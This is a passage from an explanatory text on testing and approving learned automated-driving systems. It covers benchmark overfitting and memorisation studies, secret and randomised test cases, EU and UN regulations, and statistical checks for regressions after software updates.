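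Recht and colleagues split the drop in accuracy from an old test set to a new one into three parts: adaptation to the old set, a difference between the populations the two sets come from, and random variation. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, random variation accounts for about one percentage point at most. To separate the other two parts, they compared many models. The later, better models had gone through more rounds of tuning on the old sets, so they should have lost the most if adaptation were the cause. On CIFAR-10, however, the best model lost 2.9 points and the weakest lost 12.5. The ranking of the models hardly changed, and each point of progress on the old test corresponded to 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 set and 1.1 on the new ImageNet set. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder.

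This argument works against adaptation that grows with a model's score. It would not reveal an advantage that all the models share equally.

In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) attributed much of the ImageNet drop to the way the new images were matched to the old ones. Recht and colleagues had asked about ten people per image whether the label was right, and matched images by the share who agreed. But the new images came from a pool with more unclear photographs, and some of these passed because ten people happened to agree. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 people about each image, average agreement was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

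A tester who matches pedestrian scenes by asking a few colleagues how difficult each scene looks will make the same mistake. New reviewers should rate both sets again after the selection.

However, machine-learning competitions provide evidence that participants can adapt to a test when they see a score after every submission. The competition platform Kaggle therefore divides its test data into a public part, on which participants see their scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. In a 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, one team led the public ranking but finished eighth. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to overfitting, because the team said it had adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to improve the public score. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) shows large gaps between public and private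 scores in several competitions.

Competition entries do not always overfit to the public test data. *The Ladder* (2015) reanalyzed 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality contest and found that the leading entries did slightly worse on the public part of the test set than on the private part, probably because the public part happened to contain more hard examples. Reusing a test set seems to do limited harm if developers use it mainly to compare broadly similar models. It does more harm if they tune directly to the score, which a manufacturer has a strong incentive to do when approval depends on a published test.

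### Familiar streets in driving benchmarks

A model can memorise more from driving tests than from collections of unrelated photographs because different recordings can cover the same roads. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) studied NAVSIMv1, a benchmark in which a model is given a moment from a recorded drive and plans the next four seconds. It found that 89.6% of the test scenes lie within 4 m of a training scene.

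Researchers redivided the recordings so that training and test areas hardly overlapped, and trained each model once on the old division and once on the new one. They then scored both versions of each model from 0 to 100 on the same 7,941 scenes. Neither version had been trained on these scenes, but the old division's training data often included the same street from another drive.

| Model | Change with each version on its own test set | Change on the same scenes |
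|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | −2.1 | −6.1 |
| Latent TransFuser | −0.3 | −3.8 |
| DrivoR | −1.4 | −3.4 |
| Ego-MLP (no cameras or other sensors) | +2.3 | −1.5 |

The new test set used in the middle column is probably easier, because Ego-MLP, which cannot recognise streets, scores 2.3 points higher on it. This would explain why Latent TransFuser seems to lose almost nothing without familiar streets in that unmatched comparison, where it is judged by its own test set. Subtracting Ego-MLP's change gives a rough correction. Latent TransFuser then loses 2.6 points by the middle column and 2.3 by the last, and DiffusionDrive loses 4.4 and 4.6. The correction works less well for DrivoR, whose two losses differ more (3.7 and 1.9), perhaps because Poh and colleagues trained it only once on each division.

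Further results suggest that memorisation was the cause. DiffusionDrive's old version scored 6.9 points higher than the new one where a training drive had passed within 5 m in the same direction, but only 0.7 points higher elsewhere. Models trained on the old division also drew roads that lay outside the cameras' view. Most of the loss came from complete failures, mainly plans that left the road. The share of scenes in which DiffusionDrive scored zero rose from 5.4% to 10.6%.

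Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), from the supplier Bosch, report contrary evidence in *Driving on Memory*. They trained DrivoR without any scenes from Pittsburgh and tested it there on the second version of NAVSIM. It scored 42.7, while a model trained in the city scored 39.0. When Poh and colleagues repeated the experiment on recorded scenes with DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser, both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh. Poh and colleagues note that the Bosch test includes artificial views from beside the recorded path, where memory may help less. The models also differed, so the two results do not necessarily conflict.

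The Bosch team found another weakness in the benchmark. They replaced DrivoR's camera images with information stored from earlier drives at the same place, so it had data about the street but not the current traffic. It still scored 91.1 on NAVSIMv1, compared with 93.7 with cameras. The recorded speed and acceleration at the start often show that the driver is already braking, and a cautious plan is usually safe for four seconds. On Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark with longer interactive routes that start from a standstill, the score fell from 61.0 to 34.7. Moving the NAVSIM test to an unfamiliar city would not fix this weakness. Löwens and colleagues recommend running longer closed-loop tests and adding road users that force the car to react.

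*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports a leading score on Bench2Drive but calls it more of a "training" benchmark, because the models have already driven in its test environments. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026), in *Fail2Drive*, therefore built 100 pairs of CARLA routes with the same location and traffic, where one route in each pair contains something new, such as an animal instead of a pedestrian. The success rates of seven learned models were on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the routes with something new. SimLingo's fell from 79.3% to 55.0%.

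This drop measures more than adaptation, because the new element can make a route harder as well as unfamiliar. In the most extreme scenario, a wall blocks the road, usually with a full-size picture of a road printed on it. The four strongest models all failed it completely. A rule-based driving program lost only 1.8%, which shows that the routes are solvable. But it received exact positions from the simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended it to handle the new scenarios, so its result doesn't show how difficult the routes are.

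### Production cars outside the protocol

All these models are research software. *Performance assessment of ADAS in a representative subset of critical traffic situations* (Di Lillo, Triscari and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence about cars on sale. The team, from the reinsurer Swiss Re and Stanford University, tested automatic braking in twelve production cars and a prototype on a German test track. Eleven of the production cars scored above zero for preventing collisions with other cars, and ten did so for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users. None scored above zero when the obstacle was a pallet or a tyre. Di Lillo and colleagues associate this with the lack of such objects in the test protocols of Euro NCAP and similar organisations.

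Many of the tests used higher speeds than Euro NCAP's, but speed alone probably doesn't explain the result for objects. The team first tried each unfamiliar scenario at a lower speed and continued only if the car braked.

The study has other weaknesses. The testers ran each setting once, and after a failure they counted all higher speeds as failed. Luminar, which makes lidar (laser scanners), paid for the study, and the only vehicle that scored in the tests with pallets and tyres was the prototype, which relied solely on lidar. Di Lillo and colleagues state that Luminar had no part in the design or analysis. They also warn that the makers may not yet have tuned the prototype to avoid needless braking.

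The result does not prove test adaptation either, because a pallet is lower than a car and harder to detect. Manufacturers may have decided to ignore low objects, since an emergency stop for a cardboard box on a motorway is itself dangerous. The study suggests that manufacturers develop the functions that consumer protocols reward. To find out whether those functions are tuned to the known test cases, a laboratory would have to compare performance in known and unknown pedestrian cases of equal difficulty.

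### Six defences

No single measure blocks every route, so an authority has to combine several.

| Defence | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Undisclosed tests | Training on the cases or tuning to them | The manufacturer cannot check the cases beforehand |
| Random parameters within published ranges | Tuning to particular test points | Everything outside the ranges stays untested |
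| Renewal | A gradual build-up of knowledge about old cases | Results from different years are hard to compare |
| Limits on attempts | Selection by reported score | A faulty test can cost the manufacturer an attempt |
| Independent keeper | Leaks by people with an interest in the result | The keeper may need the manufacturer's software |
| Audit of training data | Copies of test cases in the training set | Selection and tuning leave no trace in the data |

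Random parameters are the easiest safeguard to introduce. Euro NCAP already picks combinations at random from its published grid, and the US braking standard lets testers choose any speed within a range. If the running example allowed any speed from 10 to 60 km/h and any impact point across the car's front, engineers could no longer prepare for each case separately. They would have to meet the test's aim of making the car brake well throughout the range.

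A limit on attempts matters even if the test cases are new each time. Under the earlier plan of 61 runs with at most two failures, a car that fails 10% of its runs passes 4.9% of the time. If the manufacturer may try ten times without improving the car, it has about a 40% chance of passing at least once. An authority should therefore count all attempts and require the manufacturer to explain what it has changed before allowing another.

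Software competitions have tried a gentler limit than a fixed number of attempts. A scoring method called the Ladder shows participants a new score only if it is clearly better than their previous best, so they learn nothing from small accidental gains. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. Track suites are very small by the standards of such competitions, so a fixed number of attempts is safer.

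The keeper draws the cases, stores them and decides who sees them. A test laboratory that competes for manufacturers' orders may be tempted to give hints, so an authority, or a body paid by one, is a better choice. For simulated tests, the keeper also has to decide where the software runs. If it runs on the manufacturer's computers, the manufacturer can record every secret case. Running it on the keeper's computers prevents this, but requires the manufacturer to hand over software that it regards as a trade secret. Connecting a sealed computer from the car to the keeper's simulator avoids both problems but takes more work to set up.

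An audit can detect near copies automatically. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method based on perceptual hashing, which reduces each image to a short code for its coarse pattern of light and dark. Images with almost the same code are probably near copies, even if their size or brightness differs. The method would miss most of the overlap in NAVSIMv1, where the cameras passed the same place at different times, so auditors should also compare recording positions. They should ask for the settings of simulated training scenes too, because a developer can train on a test such as CPFA-50 by simulating it repeatedly, without having any photographs of it.

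### Can an undisclosed test be fair?

Manufacturers have good reasons to object to secret tests. If a car fails a test case that only the laboratory can see, the manufacturer can't repeat the test or show that the laboratory made a mistake. Two manufacturers may get cases of different difficulty. And a company that spends years developing a car should know in advance what the law requires, which is one reason NHTSA aims for predictable standards.

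An authority can answer much of this objection by publishing the distribution and the criterion but not the drawn cases. The distribution specifies which values each parameter can take and how likely they are. For the running example, the published rule might be that the keeper draws the car's speed evenly from 10 to 60 km/h, the dummy's speed from 5 to 8 km/h and the jacket from a list of twenty, and that the car must avoid the dummy in at least 59 of 61 runs. The manufacturer then knows the whole rule and can draw thousands of its own cases from the same distribution, estimate the car's pass rate and calculate its chance of approval. A car with a 1% chance of failing each run has a 97.7% chance of approval.

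Keeping the test cases secret limits repeatability only until the verdict. The keeper records every parameter and random seed, and afterwards gives the manufacturer the full list so that another laboratory can repeat any run. Before the car arrives, the keeper can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the list, a code that anyone can recompute from the list later but cannot use to reconstruct it. This proves that the keeper did not choose the cases after seeing the car. The next assessment needs a new draw because the released cases are known.

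Random draws can treat manufacturers unequally because some contain more hard cases than others. Suppose a car passes 99% of runs in easy cases and 75% in hard ones, hard cases make up 20% of the distribution, and the car has to pass ten runs out of ten. It has a 90% chance of passing if the draw contains no hard cases, but a 30% chance if it contains four. About 11% of draws contain no hard cases, and 12% contain four or more. The keeper can remove most of this luck by always drawing two hard cases and eight easy ones, which gives the car a 52% chance. Manufacturers still get different cases, in the same mix.

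Publishing the distribution does not ensure that a car can handle situations the distribution leaves out. If the only obstacles in it are pedestrians, a car that ignores pallets can pass every test drawn from it. Testing outside the published distribution would reveal this, but failing a car on such a test would break the promise that the manufacturer knows the rule in advance. As a compromise, the laboratory can run a few such tests without counting them towards the verdict. If the car drives into a pallet at 50 km/h, the authority can ask the manufacturer to explain why and add pallets to the following year's distribution.

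## Deciding on approval, and testing again after an update

By the end of an assessment, the assessor has results from several kinds of test and a file of development documents. No formula combines these into a single score, because each kind of evidence covers something the others do not.

| Evidence | Gap it fills | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of published cases | How often the car fails in a known situation | Adaptation to the tests, and all other situations |
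| Undisclosed cases | Whether the result holds for cases the developers have not seen | Situations outside the published distribution |
| Audit of development and data | Whether test cases got into the training data, and which situations the data lack | How the finished car behaves |
| Simulation | Situations that are too numerous or too dangerous for a track | Anything the simulator does not model |
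| In-service monitoring | Situations that nobody thought of, and changes in traffic | Everything before the first car is in service |

A large amount of one kind of evidence cannot replace another kind. A million simulated runs do not show that the simulator models headlight glare correctly, but a few dozen track runs can show that something is wrong with it. Suppose the simulator gives a failure probability of 0.1%. If that were right, 61 track runs under the same conditions would include at least one failure about 6% of the time and at least two only 0.2% of the time. After two failures, the assessor should stop relying on the simulator for that situation.

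In PRISSMA's report *Evidence to be provided on the development process*, Marliere, Habib and colleagues treat good test results as necessary but not as proof of safety on their own, and want an audit of the design process as well. They allow two auditors three to four days for the audit and up to 21 days for the report. A manufacturer that scores below 80 has to start again.

Two auditors cannot look through a million training images in four days. If 1% of the images are near copies of test cases, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. But if only a hundred of the million images are near copies, a sample of that size will almost certainly contain none, so the auditors also need the results of an automatic search.

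Monitoring customers' cars can find rare situations because customers together drive far more hours than test cars do. Suppose a car meets a certain situation once in 100,000 hours and fails in half of these encounters. Twenty test cars driving ten hours a day would meet it about once in 500 days. If 10,000 customers drive two hours a day, one of them meets it every five days on average. The manufacturer can then learn of a failure about every ten days, but only after it has happened on a public road.

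### A mixed result for the crossing pedestrian

Suppose the car in the running example is fully automated, and its manufacturer applies for approval on dry city streets at up to 50 km/h, by day and at night. The authority publishes the distribution of test cases and applies the earlier plan of 61 runs with at most two failures, once by day and once at night. The cases themselves stay undisclosed. These are the invented results:

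| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 61 runs | 1 | 5 |
| Upper bound on the failure probability (95% confidence) | 7.5% | 16.5% |
| Failure probability in the manufacturer's simulation | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Chance of at least this many failures if the simulation is right | 39% | about 1 in 70,000 |

The daytime result meets the plan and agrees with the simulation. The night result does neither, so the authority cannot count the simulated night runs as evidence. According to the audit, few of the training images show pedestrians on unlit streets, which may explain the night result.

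The authority should still investigate the daytime failure. A replay shows that the detector lost the dummy in front of a white van for seven images (0.35 seconds), which was longer than the car's time reserve. White vans are common, so the authority also tests the car with the dummy in front of white vehicles, using the earlier plan of 29 runs with no failures allowed.

**Approval as requested** would have required no more than two failures at night and a simulation that agrees with the track.

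Limiting the car's operational design domain (ODD) to daylight is justified if the car passes the runs with white vehicles and can detect when it is reaching the edge of its ODD. The authority has to test this detection at dusk, because the restriction doesn't work if the car keeps driving after dark. The daylight limit should be a measured light level rather than a time of day.

**Refusal** is right if the car fails the extra runs or does not stop when the light fades. It is also right if nobody can find the cause of the daytime failure and further runs produce more like it. Excluding certain streets or hours cannot prevent a fault that can occur anywhere, such as an occasional delayed message inside the computer.

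The daylight option is available without repeating the 61 runs only because the authority set separate plans for day and night in advance. Suppose the manufacturer notices that all five night failures happened above 40 km/h and offers to drive more slowly after dark. This may well help, but nearly any set of results has some speed below which no failure occurred, so the authority should treat the offer as a new application and draw 61 new night cases at up to 40 km/h.

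### What EU law requires

If the pedestrian braking only assists a driver, UN Regulation No. 152 applies, which requires two runs per scenario and limits failures to 10%. For vehicles that drive themselves, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets type-approval rules for three uses: carrying passengers or goods within a predefined area, carrying them on a predefined route, and automated valet parking. Its performance requirements apply however the developers built the system.

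| Subject | Provision in Annex II |
|---|---|
| Required safety | The vehicle must be "free of unreasonable safety risks", compared with similar transport services (7.1) |
| Acceptance criteria | "The manufacturer shall define the acceptance criteria" for judging the remaining risk (7.1.1) |
| Anticipation | The system "shall demonstrate anticipatory behaviour", for instance near hidden pedestrians (1.1.3) |
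| Edge of the ODD | The system must carry out a manoeuvre that brings the vehicle to a safe stop (3.1.5) |
| Software updates | The manufacturer must show that its update process complies with UN Regulation No. 156 (8.2) |

None of these provisions sets a number of runs or a permitted failure rate. When manufacturers define their criteria, they must consider accident data, the state of the art and the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles". The required information document has an entry for the uncertainty of the validation results, where the bounds from repeated runs would fit.

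An authority comparing the system with human drivers should compare whole encounters, including the approach, where the requirement for anticipation matters. In the running example, the car has 1.2 seconds to start braking after the dummy sets off. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would hit the dummy on every run, so even a mediocre detector would look better than the driver. But a careful driver might have seen the pedestrian waiting and slowed down beforehand.

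Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type per year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds tests for automated valet parking and prepares for lifting the limit for vehicles with this function. While parking, these vehicles may drive at up to 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path.

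Under the new tests, the authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can demand further scenarios from within the ODD. For instance, testers take the smallest road user that the system can detect and place it in up to eight positions, such as behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the authority "may choose to require tests with additional conditions". The authority can therefore vary the test parameters, which is necessary for testing a learned detector. The general test provisions set no number of runs, so an authority that wants 59 clean runs instead of one has to write this into its own criteria.

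### The UN regulation and its status

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted its first rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the rules set common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. They consist of a UN regulation for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, and a global technical regulation (GTR) that also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

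The UN regulation, provisionally No. 185, was not yet in force in November 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the earliest it can be adopted is the end of January 2027.

According to the session notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely less on strict test methods and pass-fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management system, its safety case, and monitoring and reporting in service. The GTR follows the same approach. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists virtual, track and real-world testing among the requirements. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm comment, notes that authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits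 or additional tests under the draft.

This flexibility lets one authority ask for undisclosed test cases and repeated runs while another accepts much less. Under the mutual-recognition agreement, an approval from one country can be valid in others. The drafting group is therefore keeping a guidance and interpretation document alongside the rules. GlobalAutoRegs also lists a plan for at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029.

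Work on ordinary emergency braking continues separately. At a meeting in Tokyo in early November 2026, the UN group responsible agreed that night tests with pedestrians are a priority and set September 2028 as the target for new requirements to enter into force.

### What the rules say about AI

WP.29's June 2024 paper on AI (WP.29/1182) is guidance, not law. As summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), it recommends validating and assessing AI systems before deployment. It also states that software updates from AI functionality "shall not significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification".

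The word "significantly" is hard to apply when a network is retrained. A hand-written change to the parking function normally does not affect emergency braking. Retraining a perception network that both functions use may change both slightly, and nobody can tell from the list of changed weights whether either function has changed significantly.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence in road vehicles* (2024) records a British statement that several UN regulations, including No. 152, require an assessment of functional safety, although the UN has no framework for assessing AI in safety-critical systems. The proposal for a working group on the subject, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, also states that authorities lack a frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop such systems.

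The working group has since compiled a catalogue of risks. GlobalAutoRegs describes an April 2026 version with 23 entries, including insufficient test coverage, data that differ from the training data, and models whose reasoning nobody can inspect. The UK proposed adding a lack of independence between developers and testers as another risk. For many of the risks, the catalogue refers to ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles. The scope given in BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence* includes inadequate outputs as well as systematic errors and random hardware faults. This matters because a network can miss a pedestrian even when nothing is broken.

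The group's reference document is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) notes the draft's finding that current rules may need to be evaluated to cover the testing and updating of AI. The group aims to make the draft a formal document for the WP.29 session in June 2027, according to a meeting agenda on GlobalAutoRegs.

A document summarised on GlobalAutoRegs states that regulated safety systems in cars do not train further in the field, and that retraining creates a new version that needs to be validated, verified and assessed again. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) similarly limited its 2024 guidance on machine learning to models that developers freeze before approval. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in its 2024 AI roadmap, separates learned systems, which stay fixed in operation, from learning systems, which continue to change.

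The railway software standard EN 50128, whose successor EN 50716 appeared in 2023, requires an impact analysis before a software change. It advises against using AI to correct faults in safety-related software but provides no method for approving a learned obstacle detector. A rail assessor therefore has to build the detector's part of the safety case from other standards, as the Bremen team did.

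### Does this move the uncertainty onto public roads?

In *A Laboratory on the Road*, Eriksson (2026) criticises the EU regime for never resolving the uncertainty within the approval process. He identifies three changes in the 2022 regulation: it limits where automated vehicles may drive, requires scenario tests of the whole system's behaviour instead of component inspections, and shifts part of the evaluation to public roads and to surveillance after sale. In his view, this removes the boundary between testing and deployment and makes the public the subjects of a continuing experiment.

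The European Commission says it demands safety documentation and in-use data because automated driving systems are too complex to be assessed by performance requirements and tests alone. Testing before approval also cannot demonstrate a low death rate, because that would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving, more than any laboratory can do. A regulator that insisted on such a demonstration would also keep out vehicles that are safer than human drivers. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the international motoring federation FIA welcomes the UN rules as a beginning, but not as definitive validation of the technology.

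Eriksson is right that pedestrians bear part of the risk and, unlike the vehicles' buyers, have not chosen to. The stronger reply is that authorities can control how much risk the vehicles bring to public roads. A limit on registrations does this, but only loosely. If 1,500 vehicles each operate ten hours a day, they total about 5.5 million hours a year. This is enough to reveal a failure that occurs once in a million hours, but only after it has happened about five times.

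Monitoring also has to detect failures that the car itself does not notice. The EU regulation requires the system to record events such as the start of an emergency manoeuvre, a detected collision or a failure of the system. A car that overlooks a pedestrian and passes 20 cm away starts no emergency manoeuvre and detects no collision, so it may record none of these events. The regulation's definition of in-service monitoring includes data from other sources, which an authority should use. It could require the manufacturer to save random samples of ordinary driving and use a slower, more accurate detector to search them for pedestrians that the car missed.

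### Why a small update can change everything

After a near miss at night, a manufacturer will want to retrain the detector on more night images and install the new version in every car. With hand-written software, engineers can often trace which functions use the changed lines and concentrate their tests there. In a neural network, the same weights process most images, so a correction for one kind of pedestrian can affect how it detects all the others.

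For example, a detector with only two weights might calculate a score of 0.6 × shape + 0.4 × movement and report a pedestrian when the score is 0.5 or more.

| | Shape | Movement | Score before | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running person, partly hidden | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.48 (missed) | 0.51 (found) |
| Person standing in full view | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.52 (found) | 0.42 (missed) |

The developers retrain the detector to find the running person, and the weights become 0.45 and 0.55. The detector now finds that person but misses the person standing still. A tester who repeated only the scenario that had failed would approve the update.

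Real networks have millions of weights and can often be corrected without such damage, but developers need tests to know whether a particular correction was harmless. They can design the system to limit the possible damage. If they retrain only the planner, for example, the perception component's outputs on recorded images should still match the stored outputs exactly, and testers can check this with little effort. The whole car still needs closed-loop tests. In the hybrid collision-avoidance systems for aircraft, by contrast, engineers can correct one entry in the table of exceptions without changing the advisories anywhere else.

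Under the EU regulation, authorities and manufacturers should avoid duplicate tests where possible when a manufacturer obtains a new approval to distinguish software versions. An authority can skip repeating tests whose results do not depend on the network, such as brake performance, but it has no good reason to skip the detection tests.

### Twenty-five better, fifteen worse

The natural way to test an update is a paired comparison, in which testers run the old and the new version on the same scenarios. Suppose they use 500 scenarios, with one run of each version per scenario:

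| | New version passes | New version fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old version passes | 435 | 15 |
| Old version fails | 25 | 25 |

The old version passes 450 of the 500 scenarios (90%), and the new one passes 460 (92%). Testers can use McNemar's test to check whether this gain could be due to chance. The test uses only the 40 scenarios where the result changed, because scenarios that both versions passed or both failed don't help show which version is better.

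If the update made no difference to the overall pass rate, a changed result would be equally likely to go in either direction, like the toss of a coin. The chance of 25 or more heads in 40 tosses is 7.7%, and the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is 15%. The common approximation divides the squared difference by the number of changes:

(25 − 15)² / (25 + 15) = 2.5

The result would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. With 15 scenarios getting worse, about 30 would have to improve. The data therefore establish neither that the new version is better nor that the two are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the pass rate runs from about −0.5 to +4.5 percentage points.

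The test also assumes that the scenarios are independent. If ten of the 25 improved scenarios are variations of the same junction, they may represent only one correction.

Even a significant result would not show whether the updated system is safer, because McNemar's test counts every scenario equally. As in the earlier comparison of two pedestrian detectors, the total can improve while the failures become more dangerous, for instance if the car no longer brakes needlessly for plastic bags but starts to miss children. Testers should name the critical groups in advance, such as children, night scenes and cyclists, and report how many scenarios in each group changed from pass to fail and how many from fail to pass.

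Evidence of a change can be clearer in a small group of scenarios than in the total. If seven scenarios with children get worse and none improves, chance would produce such a one-sided result only 1.6% of the time. But testers who search through 20 groups after seeing the results should expect about one false alarm at the 5% level, so a surprising result in one group needs to be checked with new runs.

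### New failure or normal variation?

Some of the 15 new failures may have nothing to do with the update. Suppose 60 of the 500 scenarios are borderline, and each version passes each of them 70% of the time. Two runs of the *same* version would then give different results in a borderline scenario with a probability of 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%. On average, about 25 results would change between runs without any update, about 13 of them from pass to fail.

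Testers can measure run-to-run variation by running the old version twice and comparing the results. Replaying recorded sensor data avoids this variation if the software always gives the same output for the same input. In a closed-loop simulation, using the same random seeds for both versions helps less, because the two runs diverge once one version brakes earlier than the other.

They should then repeat each of the 15 scenarios, say ten times with each version. The first runs must not count, because testers picked these scenarios precisely for an old pass and a new failure. The new runs might give the following results:

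| Number of scenarios | Clean runs, old version | Clean runs, new version | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Normal variation |
| 3 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 | Unclear, more runs needed |
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | New failure |

Because the testers examine 15 scenarios at once, they need a stricter standard than usual for each. If the old version has ten clean runs, the difference is convincing only if the new one has three or fewer. The differences in the three unclear scenarios are much smaller than that, but a drop to a pass probability of 70% would be serious, so the testers cannot dismiss them.

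Some deterioration will also go undetected in the 435 scenarios that both versions passed. If the update lowered the pass probability from 100% to 90% in 50 of them, a single run of each would produce only about five failures. Comparing the time reserve is more sensitive. If the new version brakes 0.15 seconds later in nearly all night scenes, a paired comparison will show the delay even though the car still stops every time.

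If further tests confirm the two new failures, an authority that blocks the update leaves drivers and pedestrians exposed to the faults it would have corrected. An update that prevented 20 collisions a year across the fleet and caused three would reduce the total by 17. However, the three new collisions would harm people who would have been safe under the old version, and the estimate depends on uncertain exposure data. A sensible compromise is to correct the two failures before approving the update and meanwhile restrict the ODD so that the car avoids the situations in which the *old* version fails.

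Developers will tune their systems to the 500 scenarios, so the testers should keep only a fixed subset of them for comparison over the years and replace the rest with newly drawn scenarios for each update.

### PRISSMA's non-regression procedure

PRISSMA's report asks the supplier of an automated shuttle to show "non-regression", which means that a correction has not caused new misbehaviour in situations the system used to handle. Its procedure covers the whole path from an incident to an update. The supplier has to describe how it will:

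1. record accidents and near misses, and define what counts as a near miss
2. find the cause, which may be hardware, conventional software or an AI component
3. correct the fault and analyse what else the correction may affect
4. demonstrate non-regression
5. find out why development and testing did not reveal the fault earlier.

For the second step, for example, Marliere and colleagues suggest confirming in the real world what part the AI component played in the incident, because simulation models are only partly trustworthy. In the fifth step, the supplier checks whether the failed situation was missing from the requirements, the ODD or the scenario libraries, and whether the simulator or the pass criteria were too optimistic. This step is easy to neglect once the car works again, but it improves the test suite for every later version.

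The report leaves the method for the fourth step to the supplier, without specifying a number of scenarios, a statistical test or a limit on new failures. It states that current techniques do not fully solve the problem. A paired comparison with repeated runs could serve as the method, provided the authority agrees to the scenarios and limits before the supplier sees the results.

Marliere and colleagues also explain why suppliers want to repair a model between major updates without validating the whole system again. Testing and certifying an updated model can take six months to a year, and the known fault remains in service during that time. Suppliers also want the repair to leave the model's behaviour unchanged over all the kilometres it has already driven successfully. For neural networks, Marliere and colleagues suggest finding the layers and weights responsible for the fault and adjusting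 only those.

Such a repair may well cause fewer side effects than full retraining, but the example with two weights shows that even a small adjustment can break a case that worked before. The supplier can replay the recorded kilometres through the new version and compare its decisions with the old version's, which is much quicker than driving them again. Cases where the decisions differ need closed-loop simulation or a track test.

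The manufacturer can install the update in a small part of the fleet first. The EU regulation requires every recorded event to identify the software version running at the time, so investigators can compare the old and new versions on the same roads during the same weeks. To keep the comparison fair, the manufacturer should choose the first cars at random, because volunteers may drive in different places and at different times from everyone else.
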